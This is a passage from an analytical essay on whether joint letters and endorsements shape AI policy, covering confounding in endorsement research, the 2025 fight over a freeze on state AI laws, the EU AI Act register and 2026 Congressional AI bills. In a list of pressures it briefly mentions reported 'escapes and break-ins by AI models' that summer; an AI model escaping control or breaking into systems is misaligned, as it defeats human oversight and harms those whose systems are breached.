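All these studies compare bills, issues or rules that had different supporters. Support was not assigned at random, so the difference in success may have another cause. Organisations have limited time and prefer to support bills that might pass. Legislators also seek endorsements before introducing a bill, so they send out the text, wait for comments and often make changes. A bill with many supporters may therefore have an energetic sponsor and better drafting.

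A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a legislature considers 100 bills. Fifty are promising, each with an 80% chance of passing, and fifty are weak, each with a 20% chance. Organisations write joint letters supporting forty of the promising bills and ten of the weak ones, and the letters have no effect.

| | Promising bills | Weak bills | Expected to pass | Success rate |
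|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a joint letter | 40 | 10 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 68% |
| Without one | 10 | 40 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 32% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would find a 36-point gap, slightly larger than California's, and might attribute all of it to the letters.

The researchers try to correct for this. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues adjusted for the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts, and for whether the Senate's library listed the bill as major legislation. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for drought, extreme weather and the amount of lobbying. But nobody can fully measure how promising a bill looked to the people deciding whether to support it.

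Large coalitions can also look less effective than they are. Groups may assemble them because a bill is in trouble, which might partly explain why they did worse in Lorenz's data. In California, each recorded instance of lobbying was associated with lower odds of a bill surviving committee. Lobbyists may have defeated those bills, or they may have focused on bills that were already contested. The state's records do not show which side they were on.

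### The freeze on state AI laws

A single case can be easier to interpret because the order of events is visible. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Letters against the clause began to arrive just before that vote and continued for about six weeks. Forty state attorneys general signed one, more than a hundred organisations signed another, and 260 state lawmakers signed a third. In late June, 17 Republican governors asked their party's leaders in Congress to drop the clause. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

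The signatories got what they had asked for, but they persuaded fewer senators than the vote suggests. Two days before the vote, Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter in the Senate, had agreed on a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The compromise would have cut the freeze to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and moved to delete the clause. By then the clause was plainly going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

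Several factors may have turned a few Republicans against the clause. Blackburn's own state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitation. Child-safety groups and conservative campaigners, including Steve Bannon, were pressing Republican senators, and polls showed that voters disliked the idea. The clause was also part of a huge budget bill whose managers cared more about saving other provisions. Paid lobbying doesn't explain the result by itself, since large technology companies were lobbying for the clause.

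The governors' letter was probably the most valuable of the four. It showed Republican senators that prominent members of their own party wanted to keep their states' powers, and the governors took some risk by opposing a clause in the president's main bill. The attorneys general and state lawmakers also had something to lose, because Congress was about to disable laws they had written or enforced. The letter from organisations may have helped to alert these officials, but there is less reason to think it moved Republican senators directly.

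The letters had helped to defeat one clause, but their conveners had to start again within months. By November supporters of the freeze were trying to revive it through the annual defence bill. Congress left the measure out, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The European register

The signatories of the letter on Article 49(2) of the EU's AI Act had the much narrower aim of saving companies' duty to register certain systems that the companies have judged not to be high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed removing this duty as part of the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments. The final text keeps the duty but requires less information, as AlgorithmWatch reported.

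Few AI letters match an outcome so closely. But the EU's data protection authorities recommended the same thing in their formal opinion on the proposal in January 2026, warning that removing the duty would make companies less accountable and encourage them to claim the exemption too readily. A legislator could have reached the signatories' position from that opinion without seeing the letter. The letter may still have helped by showing that disability groups and others cared about a provision that looked like paperwork.

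The shorter list of information looks like a compromise between people who wanted the register and people who wanted less bureaucracy. The signatories can call it a success because the duty to register survives, but that success is useful only if a journalist or disability group can still tell from an entry what a system does and why its maker considers it safe.

In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, also signed a letter, asking for a two-year pause before the AI Act's main obligations took effect. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems by a year or more, a far larger change than keeping a register. That delay can't all be attributed to the companies' letter either, since late technical standards would probably have forced some delay anyway.

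### The White House framework

The left-right letter of September 2026 asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security. Anyone can check whether the government has done so, but it would be hard to tell whether the letter was the reason. Protect Democracy has sued over the same document, so officials might release it to obey a judge or to avoid a ruling. They might also want to answer senators who are writing a bill on the same subject, or to get ahead of a leak.

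The circumstances of a release would help to distinguish between these explanations. Publication on the day of a court deadline would suggest that the lawsuit prompted it. The letter would be the more likely cause if officials published early and cited the advocates' concerns. Neither kind of release would change what the framework requires of companies. The letter's value would depend on how people used the text, for instance whether a senator cited it to show that a voluntary promise was too weak.

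### The letter to the Senate and three bills

The signatories of the September letter to the Senate called their three demands a minimum. By early December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table compares the demands with these three proposals as Hashim and colleagues described them. The verdicts are judgements about the main provisions.

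| Demand | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets binding, enforceable safety standards | Mostly unmet. It sets no binding federal standards, though the government could block a dangerous model | Largely met. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Largely met, but late. The government could block models and limit how fast their abilities grow, though most measures would take 18 months to start |
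| Compulsory, independent evaluation | Met in outline. A new regulator would set up evaluations | Met in outline. The same, as part of a licensing system | Met in outline. Government evaluators would also work inside the companies |
| A strong federal minimum that states may exceed | Half met. Stronger state laws would survive, but the federal minimum would be weak | Largely met | Largely met, once the measures start |

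The FRONTIER Act does not meet the signatories' own standard. The other two come close, although all three leave room for disagreement about evaluation. The signatories wanted evaluation to be transparent as well as independent, so much would depend on how many of the results the regulator published. Signatories might also disagree with each other about whether government staff count as independent auditors.

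The two stronger proposals also contain measures that were not in the letter. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and its limits on the growth of AI abilities are closer to the employees' petition on pacing. The sponsors evidently drew on several sources.

Much of what the signatories wanted was already under discussion in Congress before they wrote. The FRONTIER Act already had a bill number, H.R. 9925, in July, when *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it as a possible first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits of advanced developers, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Six days before the letter, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on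 the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Senator John Kennedy was due to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch" on the day of the letter, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). That week, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) noted that there were dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, so almost any sensible demand would have matched at least one of them.

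The politics around the demand about state laws did change. Two days before the letter, senators were negotiating a draft that would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three proposals in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

This does not show that senators changed their minds after receiving a letter. Different people wrote the December proposals, two of the three began in the House, and none of the three known negotiators, including Thune, sponsored any of them. A better test would be whether the negotiators' own draft dropped its clause on state law after 16 September. Dwidar's software would be little help because the letter contains no legal wording that a drafter could copy.

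Several other pressures pushed in the same direction:

- **Incidents.** The signatories themselves cited the summer's escapes and break-ins by AI models. These events may have caused both the letter and the bills.
- **State officials.** Eight days after the letter, 23 states called on Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). State lawmakers had been defending their own laws since the fight over the freeze.
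- **Public opinion.** The signatories mentioned rising public concern, and members of Congress were about to face midterm elections.

Other pressures worked against the signatories. In January a coalition that included Americans for Prosperity had asked Congress to preempt state laws temporarily. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than existing law does. The proposals that followed in December were stronger than the FRONTIER Act, so Anthropic's draft evidently did not determine what everyone proposed. But lobbyists may be waiting to see which bill advances.

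So far the signatories' demands have appeared in proposals but not in law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills, and the new versions might be weaker.

### Soon forgotten, or slow to work

People who think joint statements are a waste of effort can point to the 2023 pause letter. No leading AI laboratory paused for six months, and hardly any of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from had expected one to.

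Statements also take time from other work. A convener who spends 600 hours on a letter could instead spend them writing detailed comments on a proposed rule, which an agency would have to answer. In the House data, ten endorsements were associated with a one-percentage-point increase in a bill's chance of passing, and the endorsements may not have caused that increase. A busy official who sees several overlapping letters in a few months is also unlikely to remember which group wanted what.

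People who defend joint statements reply that this is the wrong test, because a statement can put a subject on the agenda even if its signatories don't get what they asked for. The pause letter also offers some evidence for this. Within a month, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act answered with their own open letter. They thought parts of the pause letter were alarmist but shared some of its concerns. They promised rules for very powerful AI and asked European and American leaders to convene a global summit. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address to the Parliament.

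This shows that politicians noticed and used the texts, but it is much weaker evidence that the texts changed the law. When the pause letter appeared, ChatGPT had been out for four months and European legislators were already arguing about general-purpose AI. They would probably have written rules for it anyway, though perhaps later or with less attention to extreme risks.

Defenders also argue that a statement makes it easier to take bolder positions later. Less than seven weeks after employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, the four biggest laboratories went further and endorsed slower development, and Amodei used the petition's vocabulary to do so. The petition may have given executives this wording and some confidence, since they, like employees, may find it easier to speak once they know that others agree. But Anthropic had made a similar argument in June, before the petition, and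 a summer of alarming incidents gave every company an urgent reason to speak.

The sceptics have better evidence about immediate results. The defenders' claims are harder to test because almost anything that happens later can look like a delayed effect. Testing is easier if the convener says in advance what the statement is for. A convener who wants to keep a clause in a draft law should expect to know the result within months. If the aim is to make a subject respectable, a reasonable sign of success would be that politicians who had avoided it begin to raise it themselves.

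A convener can also collect better evidence than anyone has now of whether a letter changed policy. Before publishing the letter, the convener could save the bill's current text, list the offices that seem undecided and note what each has said about the letter's request. After the vote, the convener could talk to a few staff in those offices to learn what influenced the decision, whether they had seen the letter and which signatories they remembered. Staff may be too polite to say they ignored the letter, so the convener should ask about the decision first and mention the letter only at the end.
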